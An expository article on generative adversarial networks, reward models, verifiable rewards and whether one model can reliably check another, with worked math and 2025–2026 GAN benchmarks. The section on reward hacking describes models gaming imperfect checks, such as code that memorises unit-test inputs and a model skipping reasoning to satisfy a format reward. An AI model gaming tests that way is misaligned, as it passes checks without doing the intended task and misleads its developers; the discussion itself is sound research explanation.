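# Generative adversarial networks and whether models trained in adversarial loops can check each other's outputs

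## What a generative adversarial network is, and what it means for one model to check another

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, produces data, most often images. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of generated and real items and estimates the probability that each one is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In this analogy, competition drives both sides to improve until the counterfeits look exactly like genuine notes.

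Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in loops that resemble a GAN. A second model or a program scores what the language model writes, and the score determines how the language model changes. Many language models also learn from text that other models wrote. Both practices raise the question of whether a model trained in such a loop can reliably check another model's work. Here, a checker is any model or program that scores another model's outputs.

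### The two networks of a GAN

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The generator in a GAN takes a list of random numbers, called noise, and returns an item of data. Before training, the generator's parameters are arbitrary and its output looks like static. After training on photographs of faces, it produces a different face from each new list of random numbers. The discriminator takes an item and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the item came from the real collection.

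Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator first receives a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones, all correctly labelled, and training adjusts its parameters to move its estimates towards 1 for real items and 0 for fakes. The generator then produces a new batch, the discriminator scores it, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to raise those scores. Both networks share one objective, which the discriminator is trained to increase and the generator to decrease. Training therefore corrects the discriminator when a fake scores 0.9 and the generator when a fake scores 0.1.

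The generator never receives real data and learns about it only through the discriminator's scores, so if the discriminator ignores some feature of real photographs, training doesn't push the generator to reproduce it. Ideally, the fakes match the real data so well that the discriminator outputs one half for every item.

### Distributions, gradients and rewards

A generator's probability distribution describes which outputs it can produce and how likely each one is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open language model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Each answer was a draw from the model's distribution over dates. For a GAN, imitating the real data means matching its distribution, so if the data contains as many cats as dogs, the generator should produce both equally often.

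A language model acquires its distribution in pretraining, when developers fit it to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues list the fluent but false sentence "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" among the errors such a model might produce. They also list "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which a trained model will almost never write because nearly all of its training text follows regular spelling. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model whose training text never gave Merivale's birthday cannot predict the right date, but it is still likely to write a sentence of that form with some date in it.

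Training by gradient changes the parameters. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. Suppose a discriminator gives a generator's blurred handwritten 7 a score of 0.1. The computer works backward through the discriminator into the generator to find which changes to the generator's parameters would bring the next 7 up to 0.11.

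Reinforcement learning needs only a number, the reward, for what the model did. Nobody has to supply the right answer or calculate how small changes to the output would change the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training after pretraining, gives the example of a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random. It earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the action is a whole answer, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Papers in this field often call the generator the "policy". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between answers.

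Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, introduced the name. For example, a model asked to add up the primes below 20 writes out its working and ends with an answer. A short program then extracts the answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is often a unit test, which runs the model's program on inputs with known correct outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, games with a winner, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. Checking the Merivale sentence against a database of birthdays would return a 0. In each case the reward depends on ground truth, which is information about the right answer from outside the models in the loop.

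A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that RLVR applies only where an objective check exists, and that even then the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, the program that checks for the answer 77 gives a reward of 1 to both a clear derivation and a muddled one if they reach that answer.

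Reward hacking means earning a high score from an imperfect reward without doing the intended task. For example, one of the unit tests in Lambert's book checks a Fibonacci function at the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that stored only those three answers would pass, but it would be useless for every other input. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model rewarded for a correct answer between two markers gave the answer early and skipped the detailed reasoning. The model did well on what its training measured, but that measure did not fully capture what the developers wanted.

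Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. Developers have language models write practice questions, answers to those questions, and judgments of which of two answers is better. Distillation uses such data to pass abilities from one model to another. For example, a strong model, the teacher, writes solutions to thousands of algebra problems, and a smaller model, the student, trains to reproduce them. In an older and stricter sense of distillation, the student matches the teacher's whole distribution over the next word, so it also learns which other words the teacher rated as likely. If the teacher's text includes Merivale's false birthday, the student learns it just as it learns the algebra, because nothing in the text marks it as a guess.

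### Does it resemble the data, is it correct, and what is wrong with it?

A checker can address any of these three questions about an output, but one that assesses resemblance well may be useless for assessing correctness.

The discriminator tests whether a sentence resembles the real data, and the Merivale sentence passes. It has a name, a verb and a date where real birthday sentences have them. It differs only in the name and the numbers from "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", which Kalai and colleagues list as valid. The misspelled greeting fails, and for spelling, resemblance is a fair substitute for correctness, because most real text is spelled correctly. A discriminator with a perfect memory of the real data would detect that the Merivale sentence never occurs there, but it would also reject every new true sentence, and a generator could pass its test only by copying the real data.

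Resemblance to the training data can even count in favour of a falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training data. One example is the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. People repeat this often enough that a generator that never wrote it would imitate human text slightly less well.

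A verifier judges whether an output is correct. It would reject the Merivale sentence if it had something to compare the sentence with. A fixed program with access to a birth register has ground truth, while a learned verifier, a network trained on examples labeled right or wrong, has only what it picked up from those examples. Kalai and colleagues treat correctness as a yes-or-no task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", and argue that it is in some sense easier than generation, since a model that generates only valid text must implicitly distinguish valid from invalid candidates. This is one reason to expect that a checker could be good where a generator is poor. But no pattern separates the true birthday from the 364 false ones, so without the register a learned verifier is guessing too.

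Fixed verifiers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. If Merivale was born on 2 August, a program that compares only the months accepts the wrong answer 8/29. A program that looks for the characters "4/1" rejects the correct answer "1 April". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says RLVR has no reward-model error, which is true in the narrow sense that the loop contains no learned reward model. The same passage acknowledges that a model may find answers that pass the check without being correct.

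Scoring answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is on the list of valid sentences, but a check that returns 1 for the right date and 0 for everything else gives it a 0, while a guessed date has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for the persistence of confident falsehoods, and a later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same argument.

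A critic points out a specific fault. "The register gives 2 August" is more useful than a 0, because a person can look up that claim and the generator can correct the sentence. Lambert describes Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, such as truthfulness, and then revises them. But a criticism may be mistaken. A critic could complain that the Merivale sentence should spell out the month, yet miss the false date.

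The word "judge" refers to a language model that grades or compares outputs on request, without any training for that role inside the loop. The wording of the request determines which question the judge is supposed to answer, but the grade may not reflect that question. A judge told to rate accuracy without a register to consult may have little to go on except how plausible the sentence sounds.

### Where the checker sits in training

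In an adversarial loop, one model scores better when another fails. The GAN is the original case, in which a generator trains to beat a discriminator and the discriminator adapts in return. If the discriminator measures resemblance, the Merivale sentence does well, because the score strongly rewards its smooth prose and does not penalize its false date. RLVR puts similar pressure on the generator, but its checker does not adapt. A unit test does not learn from the programs that wrongly pass it, so a trick that works once keeps working until somebody fixes the test.

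Models can also train on each other's outputs with no checker in between. Distillation from a teacher's unfiltered text does this once, and many rounds can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety. Without a checker, the false birthday enters the next model's training data. Any discriminator that later uses that data as its "real" examples will learn to treat the false sentence as authentic.

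Developers can instead filter the outputs before retraining. In the version that Lambert calls rejection sampling, a model writes about 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring ones. The checker influences the generator only by selecting which answers it trains on. Checking against a birth register would remove the Merivale sentence, but a reward model that favors fluent, definite answers might keep it and reject "I don't know".

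Real training runs combine these arrangements. By Lambert's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with RLVR, then used rejection sampling on that model's answers to build a training set of about 800,000 examples, and retrained on a filtered mix of them. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, in which fixed checks scored answers to reasoning problems and reward models handled general preferences.

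### Two senses of "check each other"

The claim that two models can check each other may mean that each gives the other a useful signal during training. It may also mean, more strongly, that each can reliably judge the other's outputs after training.

A training signal can be wrong quite often and still improve the generator. The generator learns from many scores, so random errors tend to cancel if better outputs score higher on average. Systematic errors accumulate, so a checker that always gives confident sentences higher scores will train the generator to sound confident. A reader who wants to know whether one particular sentence is true can't average out the checker's errors. Training has also already removed many of the faults that the checker catches, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it misses.

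Developers usually discard a GAN's discriminator after training and keep only the generator (Lu, 2026). After perfect training the discriminator would be useless anyway, since it would output one half for everything the generator made. Developers of language models, by contrast, do keep using checkers after training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to a question and a checker picks the one the user sees. A discriminator might have taught that model to spell, punctuate and put dates where they belong, but it would still accept a false birthday for Colin Merivale.

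## How the generator and the discriminator train each other

In one round of Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm, the computer draws, say, 64 real items, generates 64 fakes, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters by one small step. It then generates 64 more fakes from new noise and adjusts the generator's parameters by one small step, keeping the discriminator fixed.

The algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the option that takes the least computing. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much computing and, with a limited set of real items, would cause overfitting.

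### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Both steps use the same objective, V:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real items x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

D(x) is the discriminator's score for item x, G(z) is the item that the generator makes from noise z, and log is the natural logarithm. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so both averages are negative or zero. A real item that scores 0.9 contributes −0.105 to the average for real items and one that scores 0.1 contributes −2.303, so confident mistakes lower V far more than hesitant ones. The discriminator's step raises V and the generator's step lowers it, which makes this a minimax game, written as the minimum over G of the maximum over D of V.

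To find the best discriminator against a given generator, write p_data(x) for the probability of item x in the real data and p_g(x) for its probability under the generator. Item x then contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. A discriminator with no limit on its flexibility can maximise this separately for every x. Setting the slope with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

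D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This is the fraction of copies of x that are real in an even mixture of real and generated data. The formula depends only on frequencies, so a birthday that appears equally often in real and generated text scores one half, whether it is true or false.

Putting D∗ back into V reveals what the generator minimises when it faces the best discriminator. Let m(x) be the average of p_data(x) and p_g(x), so that D∗(x) = p_data(x)/2m(x). The first term of V becomes the average over real data of log(p_data(x)/m(x)), minus log 2. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_data from m, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In the same way, the second term becomes the divergence of p_g from m, minus log 2. The mean of these two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which gives

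V(D∗, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693) when they have no outcomes in common. The generator therefore does best against a perfect discriminator by reproducing the real distribution exactly.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the real data contains only two outcomes, a and b, in equal numbers, while the generator produces a nine times out of ten.

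| Outcome | Real data | Generator | Best score D∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 |

With 1,000 real items and 1,000 fakes, the discriminator would receive 500 real copies of a and 900 fake ones, so the real share is 500 out of 1,400, or 0.357. The average distribution m is 0.7 and 0.3. The real data's divergence from m is 0.087 and the generator's is 0.116, so the JSD, which is the average of the two, is about 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

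Let q be the generator's probability of producing a. The generator's part of V is q log(1 − 0.357) + (1 − q) log(1 − 0.833), or −0.442q − 1.792(1 − q). Its slope in q is +1.35, so the generator lowers V by moving probability from a to b. If q drops to 0.8 and the discriminator adapts fully, the scores become 0.385 for a and 0.714 for b, and the slope shrinks to 0.77. At q = 0.5 both scores are one half, the slope is zero, and the generator stops changing.

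The slope shrinks only because the discriminator adapts. If the discriminator's scores were frozen at 0.357 and 0.833, the slope would stay at 1.35 for every value of q, and q would rise past 0.5 until the generator produced only b.

Unlike the generator in this example, an image generator can't adjust the probabilities of its outputs directly. It learns only from the gradient that comes back through the discriminator, so its progress depends on how steeply the discriminator's scores rise around each fake image.

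### Why the original loss starts slowly, and its replacements

A discriminator first computes a raw score C(x), which can be any number, and then squeezes it into a probability with the sigmoid function, D = 1/(1 + e^(−C)). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and one of −4.6 becomes 0.01. (Many GAN papers call the network that outputs raw scores a "critic"; it is still a discriminator in the sense used here.)

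When the generator minimises log(1 − D), each fake's gradient includes a factor of D, the discriminator's score for that fake. Early in training the fakes look like static and score near 0.01, so the worst fakes get the smallest corrections, close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this problem and had the generator maximise log D instead, an objective called the non-saturating loss. The factor becomes 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same fake, and the two networks still have the same equilibrium. With this loss, the gradient no longer vanishes when the discriminator separates real from fake perfectly, but it can become erratic.

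The Wasserstein loss drops the sigmoid and the logarithms. The discriminator maximises the gap between the average raw scores of real items and fakes, and the generator raises the raw scores of its fakes. The factor is then always 1. The discriminator could widen the gap forever by inflating its scores, so developers limit how fast the raw score can change between nearby items. Under that limit, the gap measures the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If every real item is the number 0 and the fakes improve from 3 to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance also falls from 3 to 0.1, while the JSD stays at 0.693.

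Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, pointed out a different defect. An ordinary discriminator can score every item in a batch as real, even though half of them are fake. Its gradient weights each real item by 1 − D, where D is the item's score, so once the real items all score near 1, they stop contributing and the discriminator learns only from fakes. A relativistic discriminator estimates the probability that a given real item is more realistic than a randomly chosen fake, as the sigmoid of C(real) − C(fake), where C is the raw score before the sigmoid. When the fake's score rises, the real item's relative score falls, so real data keeps contributing to the gradient.

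| Loss | What the generator minimises | Factor on the gradient of a fake with D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | log(1 − D(fake)) | 0.01 |
| Non-saturating | −log D(fake) | 0.99 |
| Wasserstein | −C(fake) | 1 |
| Relativistic | −log sigmoid(C(fake) − C(real)) | above 0.99 if the real item's raw score is positive |

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, a relativistic GAN produced plausible 256 × 256 pixel images after training on only 2,011 pictures, where the standard GAN failed. However, in a large 2017 comparison that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, Lucic and colleagues found that the alternative losses of the time did not consistently improve on the original GAN.

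### Circling around the solution

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the real data if the discriminator reaches its optimum, D∗, in every round and training adjusts the generator's distribution directly in small steps. Real training meets neither condition and may never converge.

Mescheder and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with a toy model they named the Dirac-GAN, in which each network has a single parameter. Every real item is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the raw score ψx, so ψ is the slope of its scores. With the simplest, Wasserstein-style loss and a step size h, each generator step adds hψ to θ and each discriminator step subtracts hθ from ψ.

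Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator's slope, ψ, turns negative, which gives smaller numbers higher scores, so the generator lowers θ towards 0. When θ reaches 0, the fake is perfect, but ψ is about −1, so the next step carries θ past 0. The slope then rises, but it stays negative until θ is near −1. Plotted against each other, θ and ψ trace a circle around (0, 0), the point where neither would change. If the networks take their steps simultaneously, θ² + ψ² grows by a factor of 1 + h² with each step, and the circle becomes an outward spiral.

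*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to fix this, the discriminator's scores should be flat once the generator matches the data, so that nothing pushes the generator away again. R1 penalizes the discriminator for the squared slope of its raw score at real items, and R2 does the same at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of strength γ subtracts a further hγψ from ψ at each step, and with small steps θ and ψ spiral inward to (0, 0). A popular penalty for Wasserstein GANs pulls the slope towards 1 rather than 0. It limits the scores, but the discriminator still pushes a perfect generator, and training may not converge.

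### Forgotten fakes and missing kinds of output

The two-outcome example can also cycle. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that the best generator against a fixed discriminator turns every list of noise into an item with the highest available score. If the scores are fixed at 0.357 for a and 0.833 for b, the best generator produces only b. If the discriminator then adapts fully, b's score falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.333, and a's rises to 1, because no fake a remains in the batch. The best generator now produces only a, and the discriminator has to learn to penalise a again.

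This happens because the only fakes the discriminator trains on are the current generator's. Its earlier training on too many copies of a has no lasting effect once those copies disappear from its batches. Barnett reproduces an experiment by Metz and colleagues (2016) in which the real data formed separate clusters of points. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the last. One remedy is to keep old fakes in the discriminator's batches, and some developers of language models use it too.

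A generator shows mode collapse when it fails to produce whole kinds of output that occur in the real data, as when it produces one cluster and omits the others. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it follows from training the generator too far without updating the discriminator. Each output may be flawless, with only the frequencies wrong, and the discriminator can respond to them only after it has trained on the overproduced outputs.

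### Counting the traps

Mode collapse can happen even when the discriminator isn't frozen. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof relies on V being convex in the generator's distribution, which rules out suboptimal points where training could get stuck. In practice, training moves a finite set of fakes, and V is not convex in their positions. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) works out the consequences. Its smallest case has two real points, two fakes and a discriminator that can be any continuous function. The generator is trained to minimize the loss.

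| Position of the two fakes | Original loss | Relativistic pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Suppose both fakes sit on the same real point. To cover the other real point, one fake has to cross the space between them. Under the original loss, this first raises the value from −0.477 to −0.347, so collapse is a local minimum, a state from which every small move increases the loss. The relativistic pairing loss compares each fake with its own real partner. With this loss, the value doesn't rise during the crossing, and it falls to −0.693 when the fake reaches the other point.

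With n distinct real points and n fakes, there are nⁿ ways to place every fake on a real point, and n! of them cover all the real points. Sun and colleagues proved that each of the other nⁿ − n! arrangements is a bad local minimum of the original loss. Ten points give 9,996,371,200 such minima. The same result holds for the hinge and least-squares losses, two common alternatives that score each item separately. For relativistic pairing, they proved that a continuous path leads from any arrangement to one that covers every real point without the loss ever rising. This proof requires a concave loss function whose upper limit is 0 and whose value for equal scores is below 0. The Wasserstein loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to it.

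Both theorems assume that the discriminator has unlimited capacity and that each fake can move independently. Sun and colleagues extend them to neural networks by also assuming that the generator's parameters can follow any continuous movement of its outputs. The relativistic theorem shows that an escape path exists, but training may not find it. In the two-point case, the loss is flat between the points, so an unlimited discriminator would not indicate which direction a fake between them should move.

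### R3GAN

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues released R3GAN, whose loss combines relativistic pairing with both gradient penalties. They proved that relativistic pairing alone does not always converge under gradient descent, using counterexamples close to the Dirac-GAN's single point, and that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge locally. The proof examines the matrix that describes how a small disturbance near the solution changes from step to step. In the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, this matrix has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so training circles the solution. With a penalty, all of R3GAN's eigenvalues have negative real parts, so small disturbances die out if the learning rate is low enough.

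That guarantee applies only near the solution, and training starts far from it. Huang and colleagues tested the losses on StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, with all 1,000 combinations equally common. A separate digit classifier counted how many combinations each generator produced. With R1 alone, training broke down early under both the original and the relativistic loss, as the slope of the scores around fakes exploded. With both penalties, the original loss produced 693 combinations and the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. The proof had suggested that one penalty would be enough, so the experiment matters more here than the theorem. Sun and colleagues' analysis predicts the difference between the two losses.

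For photographs, researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network, summarise each set by the mean and spread of the network's internal features, and measure the distance between the summaries, so a lower score is better. On 256 × 256 pictures of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an established GAN that uses many stabilising techniques. The new loss itself accounts for little of this gain. In a shorter training run, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's techniques, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65 and kept training stable enough for modern network designs to work, and those designs lowered it to 7.05.

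R3GAN also competes with diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many passes through a network. On 64 × 64 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, R3GAN scored 2.09 in one pass, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 in 79 passes. R3GAN's recall, an estimate of how much of the variety in the real images a generator covers, was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models, so its full coverage of the digit combinations doesn't carry over completely to photographs. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

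### GANs in 2026

*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, May 2026) presents CAT, a GAN trained on 256 × 256 ImageNet images. Using both R1 and R2, CAT reached an FID of 1.56 after 60 passes through the training data. The generator produces intermediate images at several stages, and the discriminator scores each at its own resolution. Earlier designs did the same, on the theory that rough images would gradually turn into detailed ones.

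Hyun and colleagues found that the stages often produced different images. The gap between an intermediate image and the final one often exceeded 80% of the final image's magnitude, and it grew during training. Each image looked realistic at its own resolution, so a discriminator that scored them separately could not detect the mismatch. Giving the discriminator all the resolutions together made the results much worse. But adding a term to the generator's loss that penalises differences between the intermediate and final images reduced a smaller model's FID from 5.43 to 4.06. A larger discriminator also helped.

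CAT led the one-step generators in its own comparison, but models trained without a discriminator have since passed it. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced Priming Models in October. The network first learns to restore heavily noised photographs, then trains to turn pure noise into images whose features, as computed by frozen image-recognition networks, match those of real images as a group. Liang, Huang and Ling (2026) also match features in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action*, and choose targets that the generator can reach with small changes to its parameters. Their model, TDAC, has the lowest FID in the table, though the paper lists some of its run settings as still to be checked.

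| One-step generator, ImageNet at 256 × 256 | Trains against a discriminator | FID | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | 2.30 | Hyun and colleagues |
| Improved MeanFlow | No | 1.74 | Park and colleagues |
| Drifting-L | No | 1.61 | Park and colleagues |
| CAT | Yes | 1.56 | Hyun and colleagues |
| W-Flow | No | 1.33 | Park and colleagues |
| Priming-L | No | 1.19 | Park and colleagues |
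| TDAC | No | 1.05 | Liang and colleagues |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since Hyun and colleagues list Improved MeanFlow at 1.72 and Park and colleagues recomputed it as 1.74. FID is also a fixed check that a generator can exploit. Park and colleagues left out a model with an FID of 0.72 because its developers had trained it directly on the Fréchet distance. When they changed the frozen networks in their own method, FID worsened from 1.38 to 1.65, but an average of Fréchet distances over five networks, three of which were used in training, improved from 11.23 to 6.13.

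GAN training is also used to speed up diffusion models. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) start a one-step generator from the weights of a text-to-image diffusion model, then train it against real images with only a GAN loss. Competing methods combine several losses or stages. On 10,000 captions from the COCO image collection, ROAD's version of SDXL scored an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the original. Its version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 13.73 in one step, against 18.01 for the original in 40 steps. These scores aren't comparable with those for ImageNet. The one-step generator can outperform the original model because it is trained against real images. However, the one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did worse than the original on all three automatic predictors of human preference.

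ROAD's discriminator passes each image through a frozen recognition network, randomly mixes the resulting features, and scores them with a trainable part. When Li and colleagues kept the same random mixing throughout training, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and declined. The discriminator's scores did not reflect this, as the average raw score of real images stayed about 5 points above that of fakes. When they switched to a new random mixing without retraining, the gap fell to about zero.

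They also trained simple classifiers on the mixed features and found that real and generated images were harder to tell apart through the mixing used in training than through a new one. The generator had removed more of the differences visible through the mixing it trained against than of the others. Standard remedies for overfitting barely changed the best FID, lowering it from 14.54 to 14.38 at most. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps lowered it to 12.08, and a stronger version of R1 brought it to the final 11.03.

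## What a trained discriminator detects and what it misses

Developers usually discard a GAN's discriminator after training, but they can still use its scores to correct the generator's output. In the two-outcome example, the generator produces outcome a 90% of the time instead of 50%. The best discriminator gives a a score of 0.357 and b a score of 0.833, which is enough to recover the real proportions.

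### Repairing a generator with its discriminator's scores

Since D∗(x) is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), 1 − D∗(x) is p_g(x) divided by the same sum, and dividing one by the other gives

D∗(x) / (1 − D∗(x)) = p_data(x) / p_g(x)

The right-hand side is the density ratio, which is how many times as often x occurs in the real data as in the generator's output. For a it is 0.357/0.643, or 0.556, and for b it is 0.833/0.167, or 5. The ratio equals e^C, where C is the raw score before the sigmoid.

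Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used this ratio to filter a generator's output. Rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, draws items from one distribution and discards some so that the rest follow another. The method keeps each item with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio of any item, which is 5 here.

| Outcome | Copies in 1,000 samples | Density ratio | Chance of keeping each copy | Copies kept |
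|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 900 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 100 |
| b | 100 | 5 | 1 | 100 |

The 200 remaining items are half a and half b, like the real data, but the filter has discarded 80% of the samples.

Someone using a discriminator as a checker would more naturally reject everything that scores below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 removes every a, although half of the real data is a. Azadi and colleagues compared a cutoff with rejection sampling on a GAN trained to produce points in 25 separate clusters. When both methods accepted the same number of points, the cutoff lost 5 clusters. It lost 21 when they skipped the extra training that brings the discriminator closer to D∗. Rejection sampling covered as many clusters as the unfiltered generator and raised the share of points that fell close to a cluster from 70% to 90%.

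Photographs are harder to filter, because a single image with a very high score makes M enormous. In a batch of 20,000 fakes, 98.9% had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore raised all the acceptance probabilities, which yields a usable number of images but makes the correction inexact. They also added a new final layer to the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. On ImageNet, filtering lowered the FID of their best generator from 14.79 to 13.57.

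A discriminator used to filter a generator's samples can only keep or discard them, so it cannot recover kinds of data the generator never produces. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) raises this objection and proposes using the discriminator's gradient to alter samples instead of discarding them.

### When every score is one half

Once the generator produces a and b equally often and both scores are one half, both ratios are 1 and rejection sampling keeps every sample. The discriminator also would not help with a second generator that still produced a nine times out of ten. It would still score both outcomes at one half, because its scores compare the real data with the first generator's output.

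The better the training has gone, the less useful the discriminator should be as a checker. Azadi and colleagues ask why their filter worked at all, since any useful information in the discriminator should have reached the generator during training. They suggest that both networks have limited capacity, that recognising a flaw may be easier for a network than avoiding it, and that developers stop training early to save computing time. They also cite a study by Olsson and colleagues (2018) that used trained discriminators to give other generators skill ratings, as in chess.

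*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, by Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, cites several studies that found GAN images contain too much high-frequency content (variation over very short distances in the picture), which makes them easy to tell from photographs. Most of these studies attribute the excess to the generator, while others attribute it to the discriminator. In either case, the flaw remained after training, and a newly trained classifier could find it.

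### A finite list of images can pass

A score of one half everywhere proves that the generator matches the real data only if the discriminator has unlimited flexibility. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the case where the discriminator has a fixed number of parameters, p.

Draw m images at random from the real distribution and let the generator produce only those, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that if m is large enough, no discriminator with p parameters can separate this list from the full distribution by more than a small margin ε. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the required length is

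m ≈ p / ε²

With 10,000 parameters and a margin of 0.1, that comes to a million images. Doubling the parameters doubles that number, and halving the margin quadruples it.

A discriminator's average score on m random images is close to its average on all images, just as a random sample of voters gives nearly the same average as the whole electorate. For any single discriminator, the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε shrinks exponentially as m grows. Discriminators with almost the same parameters give almost the same scores, so the number of meaningfully different ones is limited, though it grows exponentially with p. Once m is large enough compared with p, it is very unlikely that any of them has a gap larger than ε. The generator with the list therefore passes against every discriminator of that size.

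If a generator produces only images from a finite list, an unlimited discriminator could memorise the list and reject only those images. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a smooth, bell-shaped distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value. A generator limited to such a sample can therefore be as far as possible from the real data by this measure, which the original GAN theory uses, and still be almost indistinguishable from it to the discriminator used in training. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, since its number of parameters sets the limit.

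The theorem proves that such a generator exists, but training may never produce it. The theorem also gives only a loose estimate of how long the generator's list of images must be. For a discriminator with 10 million parameters and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a billion images, which most people would call varied. That length is guaranteed to be enough, but shorter lists may also pass. Experiments are needed to measure how much variety trained GANs have.

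### Estimating variety from duplicates

Nobody can look through every image a generator might produce. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from how soon duplicates appear. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is already above 50%, even though a year has 365 days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of s images contains a duplicate with a probability of about

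1 − e^(−s²/2N)

A duplicate therefore becomes likely once s is around the square root of N. Conversely, if samples of size s usually contain a duplicate, the generator has only about s² different outputs.

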